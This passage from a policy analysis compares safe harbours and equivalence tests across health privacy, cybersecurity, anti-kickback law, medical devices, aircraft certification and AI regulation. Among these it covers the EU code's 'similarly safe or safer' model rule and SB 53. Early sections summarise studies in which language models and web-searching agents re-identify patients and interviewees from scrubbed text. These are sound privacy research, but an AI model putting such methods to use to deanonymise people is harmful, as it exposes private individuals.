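The list suits tables, where a program can delete the column headed "date of birth". Doctors' notes are harder to handle because they can include details that are not on the list but could help identify a patient, such as a pregnancy and a love of dressage.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, tested what language models can do with such details. They took 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, and ran them through Philter, a standard tool for removing listed identifiers. They then trained a small language model to guess six facts about each patient from the remaining text: sex, neighbourhood, the year and month of the note, whether the area was rich or poor, and type of insurance. They looked for patients in the hospital's database who fitted the guesses and picked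 one at random. The best version of this attack would find the right patient 0.34 per cent of the time, or about 58 of the roughly 17,000 patients in the test. That is about 37 times the 0.0091 per cent achieved by guessing the most common answer for each fact.

The model in this experiment had only 110 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and no web access, so a determined attacker today could probably do better. But the attacker had the full list of patients and thousands of labelled notes from the same hospital, which few outsiders would have. Safe Harbor also does not protect some of the six facts. It lets a hospital publish a patient's sex and the year of a visit, and the three ZIP digits it allows usually reveal which borough of New York the patient lives in. The attack is therefore stronger evidence that the list is too short than that hospitals fail to follow it.

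An earlier experiment reached a much higher figure. In *DIRI*, Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024) matched scrubbed notes on heart-failure patients at Weill Cornell Medicine to a database of several thousand people. They got 9 per cent right, even after the best of three redaction tools had masked everything it recognised as identifying. But they had selected the notes with the most identifying information, and a tool can miss a listed identifier, so the 9 per cent reflects the choice of notes and any missed identifiers as well as any gaps in the list.

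Chatbots raise a different problem, because a doctor may ask one for advice over many messages. *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations* (Weatherhead, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with 133,262 invented patients. The simulation revealed up to 11 facts about a patient one at a time, such as decade of age, race, diagnosis and medication, none of them on the list. After seven facts, the typical patient shared a profile with fewer than five people in the database. By the end, 79.9 per cent had reached that point, and 64.6 per cent were unique. Nobody was identified, and a real city has far more people than the simulation. Still, a conversation might fail the open test even though every message in it would pass the list. The "no actual knowledge" condition could in principle cover this, but a doctor cannot count how many patients still fit the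 description.

The newest agents can also search the web. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) gave 15 model configurations 822 synthetic interviews about using AI at work, based on real people and with direct identifiers removed. The best five configurations named the right person in 47 to 48 per cent of cases. The subjects had all described themselves publicly online, so hospital patients should be harder to find. Masking the names of people, places and organisations, which is roughly what list-based tools do, gave little protection. In a sample of interviews that had been identifiable before masking, at least one attacker still named the right person in 85.3 per cent of cases.

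HHS has not added an identifier to the list since the early 2000s. Its advisory committee on health data, NCVHS (2017), warned that neither route necessarily protects against future uses of the data, but recommended researching a revision rather than making one. An HHS official, Deven McGraw, told Health Data Management that critics who point to the remaining risk misunderstand the rule, which never aimed to eliminate risk. That answer is fair for a re-identification rate of 0.013 per cent, but less convincing for free text, where researchers keep raising the rate and the rule sets no threshold at which HHS must act.

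None of these attacks targeted data that an expert had certified, so the studies don't show that the open test protects patients better. An expert making a new finding could account for a new threat, such as language models, without any change in the law. But if an expert certified clinical notes in 2015 with no expiry date, those notes are as exposed as they would have been under the list.

### Ohio's defence for companies that suffer a data breach

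Ohio's Data Protection Act took effect in November 2018. A company can defeat a claim that its poor security caused a data breach if it proves that its written cybersecurity programme "reasonably conforms" to a framework named in the act. The choices include the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, the ISO/IEC 27000 family and the CIS Controls, a list of security measures from the non-profit Center for Internet Security. Businesses under federal security rules, such as hospitals and banks, can rely on those rules. Companies that follow the payment-card industry's standard must combine it with another framework from the list.

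Under the act, the required scale of the programme depends on the company's size, the sensitivity of its data, and the cost of security tools. The act's drafters stated that they did not intend to create a minimum standard, so following a framework is voluntary.

Ohio's list has no open-ended category, but its contents change whenever a publisher revises a document. A company has one year from the publication date to conform to the new version. NIST published version 2.0 of its framework on 26 February 2024, for example, so an Ohio company relying on it had until 26 February 2025. The legislature doesn't have to amend the act for each revision, but NIST can change who qualifies for a defence in Ohio's courts. The deadline can also clash with a publisher's timetable. The payment-card industry published version 4.0 of its standard in March 2022 and accepted the old version for two more years,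 while Ohio's defence required the new version after one year.

Several states have followed Ohio, with weaker or stronger protection.

| State | Year enacted | What the company must follow | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 2018 | A named framework | Defence to tort claims |
| Utah | 2021 | A named framework, or a reasonable programme of its own with elements set by the act | Defence to several kinds of breach claim |
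| Connecticut | 2021 | A named framework | No punitive damages, unless the company was grossly negligent or worse |
| Iowa | 2023 | A named framework | Defence to tort claims |
| Texas | 2025 | Requirements that grow with the company, for businesses with fewer than 250 employees | No punitive damages |

Unlike the Texas AI clause, Utah's version has an exception for known dangers. A company loses the defence if it had actual notice of a threat, failed to act in a reasonable time, and suffered a breach as a result. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, vetoed a similar bill in 2024 partly because he thought it would encourage companies to do the minimum, which is close to Morse's argument about safe harbours.

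No court appears to have published a decision upholding or rejecting the Ohio defence on the facts, after eight years and a great many data breaches. One reason is that a company has to prove the defence with evidence about its security, which usually comes late in a case, and most large breach suits are dismissed or settled before then. Another is that the defence covers only torts, such as negligence, while people whose data was stolen usually also claim that the company broke a contract. The defence may still affect settlements, since a company with a good audit report can offer less, but settlements are mostly private.

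Nobody can yet say what "reasonably conforms" means. An auditor can certify a company under ISO/IEC 27001, the main document in the ISO family, but the NIST framework has no certificate or pass mark. A company that has met most of its goals but postponed a few would have to persuade a judge that this was good enough.

### Thirty years of additions to the anti-kickback list

The federal Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully pay for referrals of patients covered by Medicare or other federal health programmes. Read broadly, that could include a lot of ordinary business, such as a hospital renting an office to a doctor who can send it patients, or a laboratory paying such a doctor to interpret tests. In 1985 a federal appeals court held, in *United States v. Greber*, that a payment is illegal if any one of its purposes is to induce referrals. Congress responded to the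 resulting worry in 1987 by ordering HHS to list arrangements that would not be prosecuted.

HHS issued the first safe harbours, about ten of them, in July 1991. They covered matters such as office rent, equipment leases, employees' salaries and discounts. HHS added eight more in 1999, several of them for rural and underserved areas. In 2006 it let hospitals give doctors software for electronic prescriptions and health records. The health-records safe harbour had an expiry date, which HHS later postponed and then removed in 2020. The 2020 rules also added seven safe harbours, including one for donated cybersecurity technology. The regulation's lettered paragraphs now run from (a) to (kk).

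The most important of the 2020 additions updated a list that had gone out of date. The early safe harbours were designed for a system in which Medicare paid for each service separately and the main danger was unnecessary treatment. One required the parties to fix a doctor's total pay in advance. By the 2010s Medicare was trying to reward hospitals and doctors for keeping patients healthy, but hospitals that wanted to share those rewards with doctors often could not fit their plans into any safe harbour. HHS took most of a decade to fix this through formal rulemaking.

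Since 1996, HHS has had to ask the public every year to propose new or modified safe harbours. The proposals come mostly from hospitals, drug companies and others who want protection for an arrangement they already have in mind.

An arrangement outside the list is not automatically illegal, because the government still has to prove intent. A company can ask the HHS inspector general for an advisory opinion before it starts. The opinion binds HHS and the company that asked, but no other company can rely on it. The inspector general has issued several hundred since 1997, and in many of them approved arrangements that fit no safe harbour but seemed unlikely to do harm. Each opinion is an open-ended judgment about one arrangement, and together they give other companies' lawyers a fair idea of how the office decides.

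The inspector general sometimes refuses to approve a plan, as happened when Pfizer asked whether it could cover Medicare patients' share of the cost of a heart drug priced at about $225,000 a year. Pfizer sued, and in 2022 a federal appeals court sided with the government. Because Pfizer had asked before going ahead, it did not risk prosecution.

The Stark Law applies to many of the same relationships but makes its list of exceptions exclusive. Regardless of intent, a hospital that has a financial relationship with a doctor cannot bill Medicare for certain services the doctor refers there, such as laboratory tests and hospital stays, unless the relationship meets every condition of a listed exception.

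Suppose a hospital rents an office to a doctor at the market price, but nobody signs the lease. The arrangement falls outside the anti-kickback safe harbour for rent, which requires a signed agreement, but the hospital has committed no crime because it was not trying to buy referrals. Under the Stark Law, however, the missing signature alone could make the hospital return every Medicare payment for services that doctor referred. Honest hospitals often broke this rule, and HHS now gives the parties 90 days to finish the paperwork.

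In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld a judgment of $237 million against Tuomey, a South Carolina hospital, over part-time employment contracts with 19 doctors. The hospital had consulted several lawyers, but one of them had warned it about the contracts. A judge who agreed with the result called the law "a booby trap rigged with strict liability".

HHS has had to extend the Stark exceptions too, and in 2020 it added exceptions for cybersecurity donations and for payments that reward good results. The pressure to extend a list is greater when the list is exclusive. A hospital with a harmless arrangement outside the anti-kickback list can argue that it had no unlawful intent or ask HHS for an opinion, while under the Stark Law it has to change the arrangement or get the list changed.

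### Certainty, age and the direction of pressure

A list provides certainty when people can check whether they have met its requirements. A hospital can check whether it has deleted every telephone number, and a landlord can check whether the lease has a signature. An Ohio company cannot check in the same way whether it "reasonably conforms" to a long cybersecurity framework with no pass mark. The Ohio test is closer to a general legal standard that names documents to consult. The AI statutes that name the NIST framework offer this weaker kind of protection.

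The lists also differ in how well they have kept up with change. HHS did not update the health-privacy list as attackers' methods improved. Ohio's cybersecurity list stays current, but private bodies and a federal agency decide what goes into it. HHS controls the anti-kickback list, which has lagged years behind changes in how Medicare pays.

The health-privacy list has hardly changed in over twenty years, while the anti-kickback list has roughly tripled in length. The most likely explanation is that companies ask for new anti-kickback safe harbours because these permit something, but have little reason to ask for new identifiers on the privacy list, which would forbid something and make the data less valuable. Jiang and colleagues argue that the multi-billion-dollar market in de-identified notes discourages hospitals from adopting stronger protection. Patients would benefit from a longer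 list, but few know that anyone shares their records. If AI developers can earn protection by following any one of several frameworks, they will have good reason to propose easier ones and little reason to propose making a demanding new test compulsory.

All of this experience is with harms that are frequent and mostly limited. Researchers could measure Safe Harbor because they had hundreds of thousands of records, knew the right answer for each, and could attack copies without hurting anyone. A rate of 0.34 per cent means that a few patients in a thousand lose their privacy, and a regulator can reasonably decide that medical research is worth that loss. Researchers have no similar population of past incidents from which to estimate a 0.34 per cent chance that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths, the threshold in California's SB 53, and an error in the list could do all its damage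 at once.

These regimes also cannot show whether the promise of a defence makes a company more careful about a disaster that has never happened. A hospital facing repayment of its Medicare income, or a retailer facing another breach suit, can roughly estimate what the protection is worth. A frontier developer would have to make that estimate for a disaster with no precedent, which might cost more than the company is worth. In that case, a good part of the loss would fall on others even without the defence.

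## Equivalence tests and the questions they must answer

HIPAA leaves each expert to decide how small a "very small" risk must be. If a legislature leaves a gap like this in an equivalence test, an expert, a regulator or a judge has to fill it, often after the company has acted. A complete test answers six questions:

1. What is the comparator? In Draft B, the hypothetical law on guarding model weights, it was a computer with no outside network connection.
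2. What does the test measure? Security could mean the chance of a theft within a year, the money an attacker would need, or the share of known attacks that fail.
3. How much shortfall does it tolerate? "At least as protective" allows none, while "substantially equivalent" allows a little.
4. What evidence counts? A developer might offer test results, an operating record or an expert's opinion.
5. Who decides, and when? The developer can judge its own case before release, a regulator can approve the design, or a court can rule after a theft.
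6. Who has the burden of proof?

The result of an equivalence test can depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose testers try 20 times to steal weights from a disconnected computer and 20 times from a developer's networked system, and succeed once against the first and twice against the second. That difference could easily be luck, so the developer probably loses if it must prove that its system is as secure, but probably wins if the regulator must prove that it is less secure.

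### Four kinds of comparator

The narrowest comparator is a listed practice, as in Draft C. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists security measures and gives an objective for each. A developer that signs the code can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. For example, one objective is to prevent anyone from copying weights to unmanaged devices, and the listed measure is access controls with alerts. Alerts don't stop every copy, so it is unclear whether a substitute has to prevent copying completely or only work as well as the alerts. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) reports that companies outside the code must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance, and that the European Commission suggests they compare their measures with the code's in a gap analysis.

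The comparator can also be an approved product. Testers can then run the same tests on the old product and the new one, and nobody has to estimate how dangerous either is in absolute terms. But the new product can pass with a fault that the old one shares.

If the comparator is an overall level of safety, somebody does have to estimate the absolute level of risk. For example, a law might accept any security arrangement with less than a 1 per cent chance of theft in a year. This leaves the most room for new methods, because it favours no particular design. But a developer that has never had a theft would struggle to prove that its yearly risk is below 1 per cent, since a few years without a theft would also be likely if the risk were 5 per cent. A recital in the EU code comes close to this kind of test. It recommends wider consideration of innovations that achieve "equal or superior safety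 or security outcomes", but it doesn't excuse a developer from any duty.

Finally, the comparator can be another jurisdiction's law. SB 53 measures federal incident-reporting rules against California's. An older Californian provision, *Government Code section 11359*, measures state regulations against federal standards. Since 1982 the State Fire Marshal has generally had to approve new fire-safety regulations, except state regulations that must be "at least as effective as" federal workplace-safety standards. Both provisions compare what the laws require, so a strict law that nobody enforces could pass.

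### Reasonable care and benefit-risk tests

Unlike an equivalence test, a reasonable care standard has no comparator. A court asks what a careful developer would have done in the circumstances. It may consider what other developers did, but it can still find the whole industry careless. Under an equivalence test, a developer that matches the comparator passes even if the comparator is poor. The findings of *California SB 53* (2025) refer to care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", which means a developer should do more as the danger grows but doesn't give it a comparator to match.

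A test that only weighs benefits against risks, like the one in the proposed FRONTIER Act, does not compare the new model with an existing one. Suppose a new model greatly speeds up drug research but is twice as likely as any existing model to help someone make a biological weapon. A regulator weighing benefits against risks might approve it, but one comparing its safety with that of an existing model would have to reject it. The second regulator would also have to accept a useless model that was as safe as the existing one.

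### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU code's main safety test measures a model against the developer's own criteria for acceptable risk, not against another model. The developer must identify "systemic risks", which always include weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It then sets the criteria, adds a safety margin, and can proceed only if the model meets them. Appendix 2 provides an easier route for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model".

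Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets three conditions for the reference model. First, the model must either have been on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025 or have completed the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office. Second, the developer must know enough about the model's design, capabilities and safeguards, which usually means the model is its own. Third, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

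The new model then has to meet three conditions of its own:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- Its scores on short benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities are all equal to or lower than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer can disregard a minor increase in capability that does not materially increase the risk.
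- No known difference in capabilities, behaviour or safeguards, and no other reasonable ground, suggests a material increase in risk.

The developer must also add a safety margin to cover measurement errors and gaps in what it knows about the reference model.

The comparison covers one risk at a time. A small, cheap model might match its reference on biological weapons but exceed it on hacking. The developer would then get the lighter duties only for biological weapons.

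Under those lighter duties, the developer doesn't have to hire independent evaluators for that risk or give outside researchers free access to the model after release. METR reads the code as otherwise requiring outside evaluation of each new frontier model, and at least every six months for a developer's most capable ones. The code treats 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations, so the exemption could save a month before a release. A qualifying model also needs no published summary of its safety report, and no six-monthly update if it qualifies on every risk. The developer must still do its own assessment of the model and justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office.

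The rule helps the AI Office concentrate on the most advanced models. In a statement published with the chapter, the chairs say they drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 developers, and warn that the AI Act's computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models. A speaker in the talk *The EU Code of Practice* calls the rule "a pretty broad ranging clause". The rule seems best suited to smaller or cheaper versions of an existing model, because a new flagship would normally score higher than its predecessor and so fail the benchmark condition.

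The weakest part is probably the treatment of models released before July 2025. They can serve as references without having passed the code's assessment if the developer knows enough about them and has no reason to think them unsafe. A developer may have learned a lot from a year of public use, but the lack of known disasters doesn't show that anyone looked for the danger.

### SB 53's clause on federal reporting rules

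SB 53's equivalence clause lets a developer follow a designated federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting instead of the state's rules. The federal document must contain equivalent reporting requirements and be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk.

Guidance documents qualify, so a voluntary federal document could become binding on a developer that chose it. The developer could opt out by revoking its declaration to California's Office of Emergency Services. The federal document doesn't have to require reports to California, so the state could lose information it would otherwise receive. The office must withdraw the designation if the document stops meeting the conditions.

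| Question | EU "similarly safe or safer" rule | SB 53's federal clause |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator | A safe reference model | California's own reporting rules |
| What it measures | Ways of causing harm, benchmark scores and known differences | Requirements for reporting incidents |
| Tolerance | "Negligible" error in scores, no "material" increase in risk | "Substantially equivalent" |
| Evidence | Benchmark results and a written justification | The federal text |
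| Who decides, and when | The developer, before release, subject to later questions from the AI Office | The state office, before any developer relies on it |
| Burden of proof | The developer must justify its claim, but the code assigns no burden in court | Not assigned, but a developer cannot use the clause without a designation |

Even when it only compares texts, the office may have to make trade-offs. A federal rule might require reports within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, but only for incidents that kill someone. California also requires reports of some injuries, so the federal rule would be stricter on timing but weaker on coverage. The act doesn't specify how to weigh the two.

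### A chain of models that all pass

Suppose a law accepts any model whose risk is no more than 5 per cent above that of the developer's previous model. If each new model is exactly 5 per cent riskier than the last, every one passes. After 15 releases the risk has more than doubled (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08), although no regulator approved a doubling. A tighter tolerance only delays the doubling, which takes 70 releases at 1 per cent.

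The chain works because the comparator moves with each release. If the law compared every model with the original one, the second release would fail, since its risk would be 10.25 per cent higher. But after a few years the developer may no longer run the original model, and the benchmarks may have become too easy to show much about its successors. A legislature could instead let the comparator move but require a full assessment after a set number of releases or once the total increase reaches a limit.

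Under the EU code, a model that used the lighter route probably cannot serve as a reference for another model. A model released since July 2025 can become a reference only if it has completed the full assessment, and the lighter route skips part of it. The code also requires developers to complete any "previously exempted" parts of the assessment if their reference model loses its status, which supports this reading. A developer could reply that its model had completed everything the code required of it. If the AI Office accepted that argument, each model could serve as the reference for the next.

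A developer can still raise the baseline by putting a more dangerous model through the full assessment and then using that model as a reference. But the developer would normally need outside evaluators, and would have to justify the model's whole risk instead of just the increase.

If the AI Office did allow chains, one discovery could affect many models. Suppose researchers find that the original reference model gives useful help with a nerve agent and so no longer counts as safe. The developer has six months to find another reference for the model that relied on it or complete the missing work. Later models in the chain might have the same fault, since each passed because it was similar to the one before. Under the code's general rules, the developer would have to act sooner on any model whose risks it now judged unacceptable.

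### Why uncertainty can raise or lower spending on safety

A developer often can't tell in advance whether a court will accept its measures as equivalent. Craswell and Calfee (1986), in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, showed that this kind of uncertainty can lead a company to spend either more or less on care than the law requires. In their model the company chooses its spending, *x*, to minimise

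*x* + *F*(*x*) × *D*

where *F*(*x*) is the chance that a court finds it non-compliant at that level of spending, and *D* is the penalty.

Suppose the law requires a company to spend $10 million and the penalty for spending less is $30 million. If courts never made mistakes, the company would spend exactly $10 million, because spending less would mean a certain penalty and spending more would gain it nothing. But a judge might misread the evidence or expect too much, so a company that spends $10 million could still lose. The table shows two ways its chance of losing might fall as it spends more.

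| Spending | Chance of losing, steep fall | Total cost | Chance of losing, slow fall | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 40% | $22.0 million | 40% | $22.0 million |
| $12 million | 20% | $18.0 million | 35% | $22.5 million |
| $14 million | 10% | $17.0 million | 30% | $23.0 million |
| $16 million | 8% | $18.4 million | 25% | $23.5 million |

With the steep fall, the company does best by spending $14 million, $4 million more than the law requires. With the slow fall, every extra $2 million reduces the expected penalty by only $1.5 million, so the company does better by spending less. If the pattern continues below $10 million, the total of spending and expected penalty falls to $21.5 million at spending of $8 million and $21 million at $6 million. With a $30 million penalty, an extra $2 million is worth spending only if it cuts the chance of losing by more than 6.7 percentage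 points (2/30). If the penalty were above $40 million, spending more would be worthwhile even with the slow fall, because each cut of 5 points would save more than $2 million.

When judges mostly agree on how much care is enough, a little extra spending satisfies many more of them and sharply reduces the chance of losing. The same spending has less effect when their views vary widely. A clear comparator should narrow the range of views, so an equivalence test that answers the six questions is more likely to cause overspending than a vague one.

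For a large AI developer, the size of the penalty matters at least as much. Lowering the chance of one penalty by a percentage point is worth no more than $10,000 under SB 53's $1 million cap, but $5 million against a $500 million claim. The overspending case therefore applies to a large developer if it faces a claim of that size, the comparator is clear, and regulators routinely check compliance.

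The underspending case seems a better fit for catastrophic risk under current American law. If a court examines a developer's security only after a disaster, and the chance of one is 1 in 10, the $30 million penalty has an expected cost of only $3 million when the developer decides how much to spend. Even with the steep fall in the chance of losing, spending $12 million instead of $10 million would then cut that expected cost by just $600,000. Because the court judges with hindsight, extra spending may also do little to lower the chance of losing. And the developer cannot pay more than it owns, however large the harm.

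These conclusions assume that the developer cares only about expected cost, can estimate its chance of losing, and spends the extra money on safety. The last assumption is doubtful under an equivalence test, because better evidence also helps a company win. Part of the additional $4 million might pay for expert witnesses and polished reports, which don't make the weights harder to steal. But a company worried about its reputation might spend more than the model predicts.

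Later theorists disagree about how much uncertainty changes behaviour. In *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov argue that a company may adjust its spending only slightly, in either direction, while the greater chance of a regulator's disapproval costs it much more. They use this to explain why large companies lobby for clear rules and sometimes accept less favourable ones to get them. In their 2017 summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they find that uncertainty harms companies when regulators are more likely to pursue those that fall further short. Under that kind of enforcement, extra spending would be more valuable to an AI developer because it would reduce the chance of being investigated as well as the chance of losing. *Probabilistic Compliance* argues more directly for clarity, finding that companies tend to take more compliant positions when there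 is less uncertainty.

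## How equivalence tests have worked for medical devices, aircraft, driverless cars and data transfers

American agencies apply equivalence tests to medical devices, aircraft and cars, and the European Union applies one to the privacy laws of other countries. The records of these regulators show which answers to the six questions work in practice.

| Question | Medical devices (US) | Aircraft (US) | Driverless cars (US) | Data transfers (EU) |
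|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator | A device already lawfully on sale | The airworthiness rule that the design doesn't meet | A car that meets every federal standard | EU data-protection law |
| What it measures | Safety and effectiveness for the same use | The safety that the rule provides | The overall safety of the vehicle | Protection of personal data, including from intelligence agencies |
| Tolerance | "Substantially" equivalent | None | None | "Essentially" equivalent |
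| Evidence | Design descriptions, laboratory tests, sometimes clinical data | Engineering analysis and tests | The company's analysis, test data and public comments | Foreign laws and how officials apply them |
| Who decides, and when | The Food and Drug Administration, before sale | The Federal Aviation Administration, before certification | The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, for two years at a time | The European Commission, in advance, but a court can annul the decision later |
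| Burden of proof | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | The Commission, or the exporting company if there is no decision |

### Medical devices and their ancestors

In 1976, when Congress first required safety reviews for medical devices, many devices were already in use, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could not take them away from patients while it reviewed them. As the US Supreme Court explained in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), Congress therefore let the old devices stay on sale and let manufacturers sell new ones that were "substantially equivalent" to them. The main alternative is premarket approval, in which the manufacturer of a high-risk device must show that the device itself is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials.

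The equivalence route is called 510(k), after a section of the original act. The manufacturer chooses an older device, called a predicate, and the FDA compares the two in stages. The new device must have the same intended use. If it also has the same technology, it passes. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the difference raises no new kind of safety question. A pacemaker wire with a different coating might pass after laboratory tests of how the coating wears. A wire that also released a drug would raise new questions about dosing, so it would probably need full approval.

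In *Lohr* the Court contrasted an average of 20 hours' review under 510(k) with 1,200 hours for full approval, and lower courts have repeated the comparison since. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, added in *Goodlin v. Medtronic* (1999) that the FDA considers only whether the two devices are equivalent, however unsafe the older one is. The 20-hour figure is out of date. Shapiro traced it to an official's testimony in 1987 in *Federal Courts Erroneously Continue to Claim that FDA Only Spends 20 Hours* (2015). He asked the FDA for a newer figure, but it had no records to provide.

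The objection in *Goodlin* doesn't depend on the number of hours. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, reviewed the 510(k) route at the FDA's request. It concluded that a comparison with older devices, many of which had never been systematically assessed, could not establish that a new device was safe and effective. It did not claim that the devices on sale were generally dangerous. It recommended replacing the route, but the FDA kept it.

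Most recalled devices came through 510(k), but a 510(k) device seems less likely to be recalled than a fully approved one. Zuckerman and colleagues examined the 113 most serious recalls of 2005 to 2009, and the review *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* reports that 80 of them (71 per cent) involved 510(k) devices. But *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (Shapiro, 2014) puts the route's share of all reviewed devices at about 98 per cent, which suggests that a 510(k) device was less likely than a fully approved one to end in a serious recall. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern among 28,556 devices. Of the recalled devices, 97 per cent had 510(k) clearance, but a fully approved device had 2.7 times the hazard of recall and 7.3 times the hazard of a high-risk recall.

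Neither result shows which kind of review works better. The FDA reserves full approval for products such as artificial heart valves, whose failure can kill, so these would have more serious recalls even after a perfect review. A fair comparison would need similar devices that had gone through different routes. The closest match in Zuckerman's data is 13 recalled devices that had gone through 510(k) despite being in the highest-risk class. Zuckerman and colleagues suggested that full approval might have exposed some faults sooner, though clinical trials are often too small to catch them.

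Artificial hips provide better evidence against the route, because the comparison itself failed. In a metal-on-metal hip, a metal ball turns in a metal cup and can shed particles that damage the surrounding tissue. DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company, recalled its ASR hips in 2010, after British figures showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced the 510(k) ancestry of one of them, the ASR XL, back through dozens of devices to metal-on-metal hips sold before 1976. Surgeons had stopped using those early hips because too many failed. DePuy did not have to run a clinical trial, since each hip in the chain only had to resemble earlier ones. The FDA did not require full approval for this type of hip until 2016.

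The chain of AI models in the previous section became dangerous through small steps away from a safe starting point. The hips also changed in small steps, but their starting point was bad, and the route didn't require anyone to go back and check it. Surgical mesh, which surgeons use to support weak tissue, has a similar history. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* looked at the 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants. Two were on sale before 1976, including one with 183 descendants. The FDA's database had no summary for six of the others, and the summaries for the remaining three mentioned laboratory tests without giving the results. None of the 11 had public clinical data.

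A device can also still serve as a predicate after a recall. The statute excludes devices that the FDA has removed from the market or that a court has found unlawful, but most recalls are voluntary, so they don't trigger this exclusion. Kadakia and colleagues (2023) found that devices whose predicates had been through the most serious class of recall were about six times as likely to have such a recall themselves. Part of that may be because some kinds of device, such as ventilators, are riskier than others and usually have predicates of the same kind. The EU's code for AI models is stricter, because a reference model that stops counting as safe loses its status as a reference.

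The case for 510(k) rests on the thousands of products unlike hip implants. Shapiro's paper calls it the right approach for most medical devices. A company that makes a slightly different blood-pressure cuff would learn little from a new clinical trial, and years of use may reveal more of the older cuff's faults than a trial of 100 patients could. The FDA also turns devices down. Government auditors found that between 2003 and 2007 it cleared 90 per cent of 13,199 submissions for lower-risk devices, but only 67 per cent of the 342 it reviewed by this route in the highest-risk class. Serious failures are also uncommon among ordinary products. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) counted 3,194 plastic-surgery devices cleared between 2008 and 2023. Manufacturers recalled 197 of them, 11 in the most serious class.

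The FDA uses the same route for most medical AI. Its public list of AI-enabled devices has more than 1,000 entries, nearly all with 510(k) clearance, and most help doctors to read scans. The first product of its kind usually goes through a separate review, called De Novo, and can then serve as a predicate. In 2018, for example, the FDA authorised Viz.ai's software for alerting specialists to probable strokes, and rival companies later used it as their predicate. Equivalence tests suit scan-reading software because a company can run its program on thousands of scans with known diagnoses.

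Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) found that more than a third of cleared AI devices had an immediate predicate without AI. Comparing a device with such a predicate might show that it measures a tumour as accurately as the older software did. The comparison would be less likely to reveal a fault peculiar to machine learning, such as a loss of accuracy when the hospital buys a different scanner.

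Software also changes after the FDA has cleared it. Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to submit a plan for future changes along with the device. Once the FDA clears the plan, they can make those changes without a new submission. Anyone who later uses the device as a predicate must compare against the version from before the changes. Congress thus kept these changes from altering the comparator, although it can still shift over time because each new clearance creates a new predicate.

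### Aircraft and the spin that Cirrus did not have to recover from

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes much narrower comparisons, usually against one requirement rather than a whole aircraft. Under section 21.21 of its certification rules, it can certify a design that doesn't meet an airworthiness requirement if other features compensate by providing "an equivalent level of safety". In an example from the FAA's *Small Airplane Issues List* (2022), a manufacturer whose material doesn't meet the older rule on design strength may need a finding of equivalent safety for that rule alone.

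The FAA's *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers* (2010) sets out the agency's standard process for answering the question. FAA engineers and the manufacturer first record the problem and their positions in an "issue paper". If the FAA accepts the alternative, it writes a memorandum that names the requirement, describes the compensating features and explains why they are enough.

One of the best-known equivalence findings concerns the Cirrus SR20, a four-seat aeroplane with a parachute that can lower the whole aircraft to the ground.

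1. An aeroplane that stalls can drop into a spin. The rule in force in the 1990s required a single-engine aeroplane to recover from a one-turn spin within one more turn, or else to pass tests showing that it resisted spinning in the first place.
2. Cirrus did not certify the SR20 by either method, so it needed a finding of equivalence for the spin rule.
3. It offered two compensating features. The outer part of the wing had a drooped front edge, which kept it flying after the inner part had stalled and so left the pilot with some control. If the aeroplane spun anyway, the pilot could fire the parachute.
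4. Cirrus argued that most fatal spins start too near the ground for any pilot to recover, so that preventing spins would save more lives than making recovery easier.
5. The FAA accepted the argument in 1998 and recorded the finding in the aeroplane's type certificate data sheet, which is public.

The comparator was concrete enough to test because an engineer can count the turns in a spin and measure the height an aeroplane loses. By Cirrus's own figures, the parachute needed about 900 feet to stop a one-turn spin, so a pilot who spun while turning to land would often be too low for it to help. For that pilot, the case for equivalence depended on the wing preventing the spin. The FAA still had to weigh better spin prevention against the loss of ordinary recovery, but it could use flight tests and a long record of how pilots get into spins.

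The tests had not covered the assumption that pilots would pull the handle, and in the early years many crashed without doing so. The fatal accident record disappointed people who had expected the parachute to make the aeroplane unusually safe. The company and the owners' association changed the training so that pilots would use the parachute sooner, and the record improved. Nobody seems to have compared the accident rates of aircraft with and without these findings, so the evidence for the system as a whole is the general safety of aviation plus individual histories like this one.

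Repeated findings can also show that a rule needs changing. The FAA's rules on cabin pressure did not suit airports 8,000 feet or more above sea level, where a jet's cabin pressure has to fall to match the thin air outside before the doors open. The FAA therefore made a separate equivalence finding each time a manufacturer wanted to certify a pressurisation system for such airports. According to the aviation magazine AIN, the FAA eventually proposed a general rule to spare itself and the industry the repeated requests. The FAA also lets manufacturers of large aircraft rely on recommendations from its expert committees that it has not yet made into rules. Its *List of Part 25 Rules with ARAC Recommendations* names the requirements for which they can do this.

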